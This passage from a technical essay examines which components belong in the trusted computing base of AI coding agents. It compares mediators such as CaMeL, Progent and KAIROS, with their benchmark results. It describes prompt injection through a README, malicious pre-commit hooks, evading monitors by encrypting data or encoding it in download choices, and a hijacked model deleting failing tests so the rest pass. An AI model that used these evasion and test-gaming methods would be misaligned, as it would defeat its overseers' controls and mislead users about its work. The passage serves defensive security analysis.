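Bernstein replied that he ran every qmail service with a memory limit and recommended that others do the same. Qualys later reported that Bernstein considered the problem a vulnerability in the operating system's startup scripts, not in qmail. Bonaccorso (2020), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 4692-1] netqmail security update*, listed the flaws as vulnerabilities in the qmail package of Debian, a version of Linux. Either correct code or a suitable memory limit would have been enough to prevent the attack, so qmail's code and the startup scripts are like the disk and the storage company in the doctor's practice.

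Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objected that Bernstein's comparison of qmail with Sendmail ignored the newer mail servers Postfix, Exim and Courier. Like qmail, Postfix divides its work among separate processes, so comparing the two would have better shown how much of qmail's record came from Bernstein's programming.

### Effects that nobody measured

The Linux and Chromium studies judged what flaws from undivided software would have done in a divided system. This method cannot show how attackers would adapt. If taking over a rendering engine no longer gives them the user's files, they have more reason to look for flaws in the browser kernel. A division may therefore stop a smaller share of later attacks than the share of past flaws it would have contained.

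The later records of OpenSSH, Chrome and qmail include real changes in software and attackers' behaviour, but they have no control group, because nobody kept an undivided version of the same program in equally wide use to compare the damage. In qmail's case, the same programmer was responsible for the division, the small amount of code and the low rate of bugs, so its record alone cannot separate their effects.

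These studies all counted flaws and did not measure how much data attackers stole or how many machines they took over. A flaw that nobody exploited counted as much as one that attackers used on thousands of computers.

Researchers could now test part of this directly by planting the same bugs in two versions of a program, one divided and one not, and giving both to AI agents like those in OpenAI's Linux project. With equal spending on each version, they could compare how many bugs the agents exploited and how much data each exploit exposed.

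## What belongs in the trusted computing base of an AI agent

An attacker usually needs a bug to make OpenSSH, Chromium or qmail depart from the steps their programmers wrote. An AI agent takes its steps from a language model, so an attacker may only need to put text where the model will read it. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *KAIROS* that several recent attacks on agents exploited no software vulnerability and used only permissions that the agents legitimately had.

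### A coding agent and a README file

Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent access to a repository (a folder with a project's code and its history), a shell that runs typed commands, and the network. She asks it to set up a project she found online and make its tests pass.

1. The agent program sends the model her request, a list of available tools and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the agent's developers.
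2. The model replies with a tool call. This is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the shell and a command to download the project.
3. The agent program runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model replies with another tool call, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer.

The model only produces text. The agent program turns that text into actions, often with all the programmer's own permissions.

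The project includes a README, a file of introductory notes. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an attacker who adds a line to such a file, instructing the AI to download and run a program. The model receives this line together with the programmer's request and may reply with a tool call that carries out the attacker's instruction. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from the user. The agent becomes a confused deputy because it uses the programmer's authority on the attacker's behalf.

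### Where recent papers draw the line

Papers published in 2026 disagree about whether an agent's TCB includes the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the system prompt and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. They also include the sandboxes and checks through which tools run, the store of passwords and keys, and the private documents that the agent can search.

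However, Dehghantanha and Homayoun also call the model an "untrusted code generator" and want other software to check its output before anything runs. The model is outside the TCB for a given policy if those checks stop every output that would break the policy. Otherwise it is inside, even if nobody considers it trustworthy. The survey's list is not tied to a particular policy, so it does not show which case applies.

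*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) puts the model outside the trusted computing base (TCB). In its Trinity design, the model can only propose actions from a fixed list. A conventional program allows or denies each proposal, and another carries out the allowed ones. Hempel and colleagues run the whole agent in a virtual machine. Their TCB is the software that isolates this machine, the monitor that checks everything leaving it, and the host computer.

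Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, also exclude language models from the TCB, along with software that retrieves or summarizes documents. They concede that some policy decisions, such as whether a document is confidential, may depend on a classifier outside their TCB, but argue that the software inside it still enforces the resulting decision predictably. But if a malicious classifier labels a salary file "public", the enforcement software will release it. The classifier belongs in the TCB because it can break the policy.

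In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) give two lists of what their TCB includes. The list in their security analysis contains a registry that issues identities to agents, a local kernel that holds the agents' keys, and three interfaces to models, tools and storage. It also contains cryptography and eBPF, a part of the operating system that they use to restrict what tools can do. Their discussion of limitations adds two language-model classifiers, one that looks for manipulative text in what the agent reads and one that judges whether an action matches the user's goal. They acknowledge that this TCB is large and that they have not minimized it.

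Even the longer list leaves out most of the operating system's kernel. eBPF runs inside the Linux kernel, where a bug in an unrelated driver could let an attacker turn off the restrictions. Zou and colleagues assume the host kernel is sound, but the TCB by definition includes every component that must be sound for the policy to hold.

Zhang (2026) gives a more thorough inventory in *Agent libOS*. It includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, the programs that provide tools, the person who approves an action, and any administrator who can edit the database directly. If the owner turns on the optional graphical interface, the software behind it joins the TCB with all its dependencies, because it can reach the operator's controls. The ACCAT Guard's display was critical for a similar reason. Most rival systems also depend on an operating system, storage and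 somebody's approval, so Zhang's long list does not show that Agent libOS has a larger TCB than they do.

### Two policies for the same agent

Suppose the programmer runs the coding agent in a virtual machine that contains a copy of the repository and some private files. Everything the agent sends out has to pass through a mediator, which is software that decides which of an agent's actions take effect. Consider two policies. The file policy is that no file leaves the machine without the owner's permission. The task policy is that the agent does the task its user meant. The membership test gives different results for them:

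| Component | In the TCB for the file policy? | In the TCB for the task policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, host system and virtual machine software | Yes | Yes |
| Mediator and its rules | Yes | Yes |
| Person who approves exceptions, and that person's screen | Yes | Yes |
| Agent program | No: it runs inside the virtual machine | Yes |
| Language model | No, if the rules hold whatever it outputs | Yes: it chooses the actions |
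| System prompt | No | Yes |
| Company that runs the model | Yes, unless the owner has permitted it to receive what the agent reads | Yes |
| README | No | Yes, unless the model reliably ignores instructions in it |

If an attacker replaced the model, the new model could call any tool, write any program and run it inside the virtual machine. It still could not send a file anywhere unless the mediator allowed it. The model is therefore outside the TCB for the file policy, but only if the mediator's rules work against an agent that is trying to defeat them.

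An agent can get past rules that look for secret content in outgoing messages by encrypting a file before sending it. Hempel and colleagues concede that their monitor cannot trace a value that the agent deliberately disguises. A safer rule restricts where the agent can send anything at all. Rules about specific tools can also fail. If the mediator lets the agent run the project's tests, and the agent can rewrite those tests, it can run any code.

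Even a strict list of destinations leaves small leaks. Suppose the agent may download any of 1,000 approved software packages, and an attacker can see which ones it downloads. Each choice can convey about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), so 26 downloads can leak a 256-bit key. This resembles the leak through packet headers in Rushby's encryption device. The owner must either tolerate the leak or remove the agent's choice, for example by having the mediator download a fixed set of packages in advance.

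Files that the agent leaves behind are a more serious problem. Hempel and colleagues give the example of a pre-commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone records changes in a repository. Suppose the agent adds a malicious hook, and the programmer later copies the repository to her own account and records a change there. The hook runs with her permissions, outside the virtual machine, and can send her private files to the attacker. The model has broken the file policy without sending anything itself. To keep the model out of the TCB, someone must review the code it writes before that code runs elsewhere, or the code must stay confined wherever it runs.

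If another company runs the model, that company receives every file the agent passes to the model. Hempel and colleagues treat the connection to the model as internal to the agent and assume the company does not cooperate with the attacker. They point out that running the model inside the isolated environment would make this assumption unnecessary.

The enemy's model can violate the task policy using only the access the task requires. For example, it can delete the failing tests so that the rest pass. The mediator has to let the agent change the tests because sometimes a test is wrong. Bhattarai and Vu similarly distinguish authorization security, which means preventing forbidden actions, from overall safety, which includes preventing harm through permitted ones. Zhang likewise does not claim to stop hostile text from changing a model's plan.

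The README is in the TCB for the task policy because the model may obey it, which makes it a kind of configuration. The attacker may have written the file, so the owner cannot rely on the task policy unless the model resists prompt injection or the agent reads only material from reliable sources.

Checking the finished work can reduce the dependence on the model. If the programmer reads every change before accepting it, a malicious model can make an unwanted change to her project only if she fails to catch it. This replaces the model in the TCB with the programmer and the software that shows her the changes, but only for the weaker policy that the project contains no change she did not want. The full task policy also requires the agent to finish the task, which no check can guarantee because a malicious model can simply do nothing.

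### Language models as part of enforcement

Conventional rules cannot judge whether an action is what the user meant, so some designers give that decision to a second language model. The main objection is that nobody can examine such a model in the way Anderson required. Models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 50,000 different tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to test. Formal verification would need a precise specification, and nobody has one for "manipulative text" or "an action that fits the user's goal".

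A language model that guards an agent also has to read material the attacker wrote. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training cannot give a model an unforgeable boundary between commands and data. They want software outside the model to label each passage by its source before anything runs, and to stop passages labelled as data from triggering operations reserved for commands. Programmers solved a similar problem this way when attackers typed database commands into web forms. They began sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately.

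Bhattarai and Vu argue that if a guard recognizes commands only by their content, an attacker can imitate that content. Their proof sketch needs the extra assumption that the guard accepts some text as commands. An attacker could never fool a guard that classed every passage as data, but the agent would be useless. The argument does not show that every agent will be compromised, and Bhattarai and Vu accept that training can make attacks succeed less often.

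A low failure rate may still be too high when attackers can keep trying. Suppose a guard misses 1% of injections and an attacker sends 100 different versions. If the guard's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. A correctly implemented rule that blocks a destination will block it on every attempt.

Several of these papers emphasize that enforcement should be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same decision. Determinism is useful for audits but does not make a guard reliable. Developers can make a language model deterministic by always taking its most probable output, but then an injection that works once will work every time. A short conventional program has the advantage that people can work out what it will do with inputs they have not tried.

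The case for using a model is that the programmer wants the agent to follow some of the README's instructions but not others. She asked it to set up the project, and the README explains how. She would want it to install the testing package but not the attacker's program, even though both instructions are in the same file and both involve downloading and running code. A rule that ignored all instructions in the README would prevent the attack, but it would also keep the agent from setting up the project.

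Pre-commit hooks pose the same problem. Many projects use them for legitimate checks, so forbidding them breaks normal work, but allowing them lets an attacker plant a malicious one. Zou and colleagues add that an operating system cannot distinguish a file change based on sound reasoning from one based on false information that an attacker put in the agent's memory. In Hempel and colleagues' tests, an agent completed about twice as many legitimate tasks when a language model decided the unclear cases as when the monitor refused them all.

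The usual alternative to using a model as a guard is to ask a person, but nobody can test a person on every possible input either, and people also fall for misleading text. One advantage of a person is that an attacker gets few chances to practise on a particular programmer without being noticed, whereas he can practise on a copy of a widely available model until he finds wording that works.

How much a guard model can harm depends on what its approval can override. Suppose fixed rules divide all actions into a set A that they allow, a set D that they refuse and a set U that they leave undecided. Let M be the set of actions that the model approves. An attacker who controls the model can choose M, so the worst case is as follows:

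| Role of the model | Actions that take effect | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| It decides everything | M | All of A, U and D |
| It decides only the undecided cases | A ∪ (U ∩ M) | All of A and U |
| It can only refuse what the rules allow | A ∩ M | All of A |

The model is outside the TCB for a policy if the system satisfies that policy even when the model behaves as badly as it can. Sequences of actions matter as well as single ones, as in Schneider's example of a policy that bans sending messages after reading a file.

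Hempel and colleagues use a model for the undecided cases and describe it as outside the TCB for confinement. By confinement they mean that nothing leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it. Confinement is weaker than the file policy, because the monitor could release a stolen file if the model approved it. To keep the model out of the TCB for the file policy, the owner has to put every transfer of a private file in D, where the model makes no decisions. The owner can leave pre-commit hooks in U only if a wrong decision about them cannot expose the files.

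In AgentKernel, the classifier that judges actions also receives cases that the fixed rules do not settle, so it is in the TCB for any policy that a wrong approval could break. A model that can only refuse actions adds nothing to the TCB for policies that the fixed rules already enforce, although it can block legitimate work. But if the owner relies on it to refuse something the rules allow, it is in the TCB for that purpose.

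Zhang limits human approval in a similar way. In Agent libOS, an agent can take an action only if, among other conditions, it has a capability for the resource and the action is within the current task's limits. A person's approval cannot make up for a missing capability, which limits the damage if someone approves the wrong request.

### Rings for agents

Some developers have returned to protection rings to limit what agents can do. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which uses "execution rings" as its defence against dangerous code execution. An agent's ring depends on a trust score, which is supposed to reflect how well the agent has behaved. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, by the Microsoft employee mosiddi (2026), describes the rings differently from the documentation for Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, the part of the toolkit that manages them.

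| Ring | mosiddi's post, with scores out of 1,000 | Microsoft's documentation, with scores from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 900: full access, including changing policies | Special approval: settings and penalties |
| 1 | At least 700: coordinating agents and using more powerful tools | Above 0.95, with consensus: irreversible actions |
| 2 | At least 400: standard tools within an assigned scope | Above 0.60: reversible actions |
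| 3 | Below 400: read-only access in a sandbox | All others: read-only access and research |

The documentation's example puts an agent with a score of 0.85 in ring 2. If the two scales correspond, the blog post's thresholds would put the same agent in ring 1. The post says that organizations can change the thresholds and the number of rings, but Microsoft's specification *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* requires exactly four rings.

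In Multics, people assigned each program's rings, so an agent's good record would not have changed its ring. A trust score is a weak basis for moving an agent to a more privileged ring because it measures past behaviour, while prompt injection depends on what the agent reads next. An agent that has completed 1,000 tasks using only the company's own files may have an excellent score, but it has never read a hostile README. An attacker can wait until the agent reaches that ring before sending the injection. The software that calculates the scores also becomes part of the TCB, since raising a score gives an agent more access.

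An agent can also gain access through another agent's reputation. In the documentation's example, an agent with a score of 0.92 vouches for one with 0.45, which lets the second into ring 2. If the second agent misbehaves, the toolkit penalizes both, which may prevent a repeat but happens only after the damage.

The blog post's ring 0 is the most dangerous part of the scheme because an agent there can modify policies and so remove every restriction they impose. The agent and its model are therefore in the TCB for all those restrictions. The specification avoids this by reserving ring 0 for the system itself. It puts agents with no assigned ring in ring 3.

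The processor enforced the rings in Multics, but the toolkit's rings are enforced by ordinary software. Zou and colleagues, who propose a competing design, object that the toolkit's policy engine runs in the same process as the agents it governs. Code running in that process could change an agent's score or call a tool without a policy check. The toolkit's developers say that it governs applications and does not provide the isolation of an operating system's kernel. The blog post also describes running the toolkit in a separate container next to the agent. This protects the engine's memory, but the agent could still bypass the engine if it had another way to reach its tools.

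The policy engine in the blog post combines fixed patterns with a classifier meant to recognize dangerous goals. When the classifier flags an action, the engine can block it, ask for human approval or lower the agent's score. The toolkit's online *Glossary* describes a newer, deterministic policy core for version 5.0 that blocks an action if something goes wrong. It bases each decision on a snapshot of information from the host program. If that snapshot includes a classifier's output and the rules use it to allow an action, the classifier can still be in the TCB.

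Even with perfect enforcement, nested privileges fit agents only partly. Ranking actions from reading to reversible changes to irreversible changes makes sense for preventing damage to data, but not for keeping data secret. An agent can read a private file and then leak its contents by putting them in the address of a web page it requests. Both actions may count as read-only, but the leak is irreversible. According to the documentation, ring 3 has a default limit of five requests a second, which doesn't prevent such leaks because a private key can fit in a single request.

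Agents with different jobs also need different access. A coding agent needs the repository and a mail agent needs the user's mail, but neither needs the other's data. Rings cannot give both agents only what they need, just as they could not keep the payroll program and the tax program apart. The blog post handles this by assigning each agent in ring 2 a scope that limits what it can access.

AgentKernel and Agent libOS use capabilities instead. In AgentKernel, the agent's developer, the organization running it and the current context each set a limit, and the agent gets only the permissions common to all three:

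S = S(developer) ∩ S(operator) ∩ S(context)

For example, suppose the developer allows a coding agent to edit files, run tests, download packages and send email. The operator allows everything except email, and the current context allows only editing and testing. The agent can then only edit and test. If it starts another agent, the new one can receive only some of these permissions. Two agents started by the same agent can have no permissions in common.

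## How software that mediates agent actions works, and how well

A mediator can check an agent's tool calls, or it can check everything that leaves the machine the agent runs on. A tool call to send an email, for example, identifies the action, the recipient and the text, so rules about tool calls can be precise. A mediator at the machine's boundary can inspect only file operations and network requests, but it can inspect all of them, whichever program they come from.

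### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents the model that chooses actions from reading anything an attacker could have written. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of CaMeL's designers, describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that her plumber emailed.

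1. A language model called the privileged planner receives her request and a list of tools. It writes a complete program that finds the plumber's latest email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planner never sees it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and account number.
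4. The interpreter labels both values with their source. Before making the payment, it checks the labels against a policy. The policy might forbid paying an account number that came from an email unless the user confirms it.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to someone called Eve, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards mail and the quarantined model cannot add one. Foerster and colleagues call this property control flow integrity, meaning that only the planner determines which actions can happen, in what order and under what conditions.

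Control flow integrity does not protect the values. The email could still make the quarantined model return Eve's account number, and then only the label policy could prevent the payment. The quarantined model is therefore outside the TCB for the policy that untrusted text adds no actions. It is inside the TCB for the policy that the right person gets paid, unless the label check catches every wrong account.

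The planner also has to know the steps in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in her email, the planner cannot read the list to find out the steps. In Hempel and colleagues' tests, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of 0% on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

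Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar problem, because they normally look at the screen before each click. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program with branches for whatever the screen might show, such as a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simpler simulated tasks. Agents built this way kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

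An attacker could still influence which branch the program took. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could trigger the branch for closing cookie notices, making the agent click a link to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on labels because a click on a screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

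Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with the to-do list by letting the policy change as the agent works. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on the call's inputs. Conventional software checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules. Shi and colleagues give this example:

1. A user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
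2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The model proposes rules that let the agent read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. These rules expand the policy, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The model proposes allowing Slack messages only to alice. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change automatically.
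4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model that writes the rules, it may propose letting the agent send email, but that is an expansion and needs approval. Without approval, Progent blocks the agent's attempt and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ without approval only if

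A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

To check this, Progent uses z3, the solver in which Philipp found wrong answers. z3 searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. Suppose P allows payments of up to $100. If P′ allows payments of up to $50, there is no such call. If P′ also allows payments of any size to Eve, z3 will find one, such as a payment of $200 to Eve. A wrong answer could let an expansion through without approval, so z3 is in the TCB for this guarantee.

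On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But Shi and colleagues made Progent approve every expansion automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user, so the approval requirement stopped nothing and the results mainly measure how well the language model wrote rules. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, which the model writes before the agent has read anything, cut successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so this review may not take much time.

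Hempel and colleagues found that 11.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Progent and that the agent completed 78.2% of ordinary tasks. They used a different model and had nobody available to approve actions, so their figures are hard to compare with Shi and colleagues'. They also quote AgentDyn's results, in which an agent completed 6.7% of the open-ended tasks with Progent and 53.3% without a defence.

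Progent is not designed to stop attacks that use only the tool calls a task requires. For example, an attacker might use a web page to persuade a shopping agent to choose their product from several that match the user's request.

### Why a script can escape a check on tool calls

Suppose a mediator lets a coding agent edit a project's files and run its tests. An injection makes the agent write a test that reads the programmer's private key and sends it to a server. The mediator allows the tool call that writes the test file and the one that runs the tests. When the test runs, it opens the key file and connects to the server through requests to the operating system's kernel. These requests are not tool calls, so the mediator never checks them. Anderson found the same weakness in GCOS III, where the check worked but was not always invoked.

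A mediator can try to work out what a command or script will do before allowing it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one that rewrites shell commands in a plainer form, for instance by replacing a variable with its value, and then checks them against 170 rules. It also looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it somewhere. It gave the right verdict on about 93% of disguised commands, but Yang had revised the rules before this test and does not claim that the test commands were unseen. An attacker can keep trying other disguises, and no checker can predict what every program will do. A script could also download its harmful part after passing the check.

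Users can install Progent as a proxy between the agent and its external tools, but it then misses calls to any tools built into the agent program. Developers can cover those calls by adding Progent to the program's own code. Neither arrangement controls what a script does once it is running, so the owner also has to confine the script.

### KAIROS: holding actions at the edge of the machine

KAIROS, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent can affect the outside world only through the project's files, the network, and the terminal where it receives its task and reports the result. KAIROS lets the agent read the project's real files but stores its changes in a separate layer. All network traffic goes through a proxy on the host computer, which can decrypt it because the virtual machine accepts the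 proxy's certificates. Tool calls and scripts both reach the monitor as file operations and network requests.

For each action, the monitor applies a policy written by the owner:

- It refuses the action if a rule forbids it.
- It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as its destination, come from a trusted source, and the destination is cleared to receive any sensitive data it carries.
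- It defers every other action.

For example, if the user's request names a web address, the monitor lets the agent send public data there. If the agent found the address in an email, the monitor defers the agent's request. The monitor cannot trace how the model arrived at a value, so it compares text and treats a value as trusted if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces.

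The agent keeps working while an action is deferred. Changes to files stay in the separate layer. Requests that would change something elsewhere wait at the proxy, and the agent receives a placeholder reply. The monitor has to decide on a request for a web page immediately, because the agent needs the contents.

Before any deferred action takes effect, a language model decides whether to release it. This model receives the user's task, the policy, the deferred actions, the sources of their values and a record of the agent's past actions. It cannot override a refusal and is outside the TCB for confinement.

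Hempel and colleagues illustrate this with a pre-commit hook:

1. Alice asks the agent to set up a project. Eve has written a setup guide that tells the agent to install a hook.
2. The agent writes the hook. No rule forbids hooks, but this one came from an untrusted guide, so the monitor defers the change. The hook now exists in the agent's copy of the project but not in Alice's.
3. The agent records a change in the repository, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine.
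4. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve. The policy forbids this, so the monitor refuses the request.
5. The language model takes the attempted theft as evidence against the hook and refuses to release it. The monitor discards the hook and tells the agent to continue with the rest of the task.

With deferral, the monitor doesn't have to allow or forbid the hook at step 2, before the hook has done anything suspicious. Deferral uses the extra power that Ligatti and colleagues gave their monitors, which can suppress an action and insert it later.

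The monitor catches this hook because the hook attacks while the agent is still working. Eve could instead write one that does nothing when it detects a virtual machine. The language model would then have to judge the hook by its text and the guide it came from. If the model released the hook, the hook would attack later on Alice's own computer, with her permissions.

### How KAIROS performed

AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attacks in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office settings. Hempel and colleagues tested the defences on it with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model:

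| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| KAIROS, refusing every deferred action | No measurable change from KAIROS | 42.7% | 34.7% |

The difference between 82.7% and 85.1% is only about two tasks, and Hempel and colleagues ran each test once. The results therefore show no measurable loss in performance on ordinary tasks, but they are not evidence that KAIROS makes an agent more capable. The improvement during attacks is larger. An undefended agent that follows an injection often abandons the user's task, whereas KAIROS blocks the injected action and prompts the agent to continue.

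Refusing every deferred action halved the number of ordinary tasks completed, although the policy released 83% of the actions in those tasks without consulting the language model. A single refusal can ruin a task. If each action independently has an 83% chance of immediate release, a task with four actions has a chance of

0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47

of getting through without a deferral. The language model released all but one of the deferred actions in ordinary tasks. During attacks, it let through almost nothing harmful that a blanket refusal would have stopped.

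KAIROS did less well when the attacker could adapt. In the AutoDojo benchmark, another language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, learning only whether the previous version worked. With a weaker model running the agent, 8.8% of these attacks succeeded against KAIROS, compared with 7.7% against Progent and 52.4% with no defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judging model treated the document's instructions as authorized. Hempel and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the policy and the judging model. Such an attacker could probably do better, so they treat 8.8% as a minimum success rate.

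On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7% and had little effect on ordinary tasks. During attacks, however, the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence, because later steps often depended on actions the monitor was holding.

KAIROS added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Consulting the language model increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary tasks and 33.6% during attacks.

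These speed measurements come from the virtual machine, but the attack tests do not. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. The adapter gave the monitor the tool's name and inputs, which the monitor would not see at the edge of a real machine. With less information, the policy would probably have to defer more actions. The attack tests therefore measure how well the policy and the language model make decisions, but not how well KAIROS contains a hostile script.

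### The price of blocking attacks

Hempel and colleagues rank defences by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. KAIROS scores 0.83, an undefended agent 0.44 and CaMeL 0.38. This ranks CaMeL below no defence, but the measure gives the two shares equal weight, and someone whose agent can access a bank account would probably care more about stopping attacks.

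The best choice depends on how much an attack costs. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 unit, a successful attack costs c units, and a share q of tasks contain an attack. Let B be the share of ordinary tasks completed, D the share completed during attacks, and S the share of attacks that succeed. The average value of a task is then

(1 − q)B + qD − qSc

If one task in 100 contains an attack, the AgentDojo results give these values:

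| Defence | Average value of a task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 − 0.0047c |
| CaMeL | 0.380 − 0.00002c |
| KAIROS | 0.849 − 0.00027c |

CaMeL is better than no defence if the harm from a successful attack outweighs the value of about 95 completed tasks. It is better than KAIROS only if that harm outweighs the value of about 1,900 completed tasks. Harm that large is plausible when an agent can empty a company's account, but not when it can only spoil a draft document.

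How much a mediator hinders an agent also depends on the kind of work. *NOMOS* (2026) tested mediators that let an agent act only on targets the user had named. They reduced the share of tasks completed by 5.0 percentage points for travel and 8.3 for banking, neither of which was statistically significant, but by 76 points for Slack. People usually name whoever they want to pay, but an agent working in Slack often has to read messages to find out whom to write to.

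In NOMOS, a language model turns written policies into rules, and other software checks the rules for mistakes before they take effect. Without one of these checks, up to 14.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of task. Rules written by a model are part of the configuration, so they need as much checking as the program that enforces them.

Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and colleagues, learns what a particular agent normally does from records of earlier runs, instead of relying on written rules for most decisions. A language model judges the cases that its other checks cannot settle. On the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

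Sequeira and colleagues compare restricting an agent to its usual work with shrinking a TCB by removing unnecessary code. The restriction reduces what an attacker can make the agent do, but the classifier, the records it learned from and the judging model all become part of the TCB for any policy that a wrong decision could break. Agent-Sentry also relies partly on the agent's own account of where each value came from, which a hijacked model could falsify.

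### A machine-checked definition of a secure agent

Benchmarks can show that particular attacks fail, but a proof about all attacks needs a definition of a successful defense. One possible definition is that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's private data. That would rule out a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares an agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Let O(s, m) be what an attacker observes when the private data is s and the attacker sends text m, and let V(s, m) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the agent is relatively secure if, for any private data s₁ and s₂,

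O(s₁, m) ≠ O(s₂, m) for some m implies V(s₁, m′) ≠ V(s₂, m′) for some m′

An injection must not let the attacker learn anything that the plan would never reveal. If the assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar is acceptable, because an honest request would have obtained it too, but one that also obtains a password reset code is not.

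Dongol defines a monitor by its starting state, a function that allows or denies each request, and a function that updates the state after each step. In the simplest case, the state is the set C of tools the agent may use. When the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor removes a fixed set R of tools, so C becomes C \ R. Dongol calls this a fence.

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarize an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which contains an instruction to put the number in a web address and fetch it. If C still contains the tool for fetching web pages, the attacker receives the number. With a fence, reading the email removes that tool from C, so the monitor denies the request.

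Dongol proved that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction, under these conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call.
- The monitor never gives those tools back.
- The moments at which the model obeys do not depend on private data or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or which requests the monitor denied.

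The restriction on the tool also has to take effect no later than when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the agent reads the email, then the private data, and only then gives up the tool, an injection in the email can cause the agent to misuse the tool before giving it up.

An agent that has read an email cannot reply to it if the fence has withdrawn the tool for sending mail. Dongol's definition does not measure this loss of function, because the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that denies every action therefore counts as secure, just as Schneider's monitor could keep a secret by stopping a program from doing anything.

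One way to keep the sending tool is to ask the user to approve the exact message, so that an injection can send only that message. If Alice instead approves the next use of the tool, an injection can use her approval to send private data before the agent sends her reply.

Dongol also modelled labels like CaMeL's, which stop the agent from sending private data directly. A plan can still leak that data indirectly. Suppose the plan sends "1" if the quarantined model answers yes and "0" if it answers no. Neither message carries a private label, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to prevent this, which also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model it.

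Dongol produced the proofs, about 31,600 lines of Isabelle, with Claude's help, and Isabelle checked them. They apply to models of agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text, so they do not cover the ordinary agents that KAIROS can run, which choose each action as they go. They also don't show that any particular program implements the model correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses that problem with machine-checked proofs about the interpreter itself, which calls the language model. Its guarantee covers agents that generate and run code, if the code is in the interpreter's own language.

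### What each design still trusts

The membership test gives a different TCB for each design, partly because each design enforces a different policy. Every TCB also includes the processor, the operating system and the settings.

| Design | Policy | Components in the TCB |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text adds no actions | Planner model, interpreter and tools |
| Progent | The set of allowed tool calls never grows without approval | Rule checker, z3, approval software, and the agent program if Progent runs inside it |
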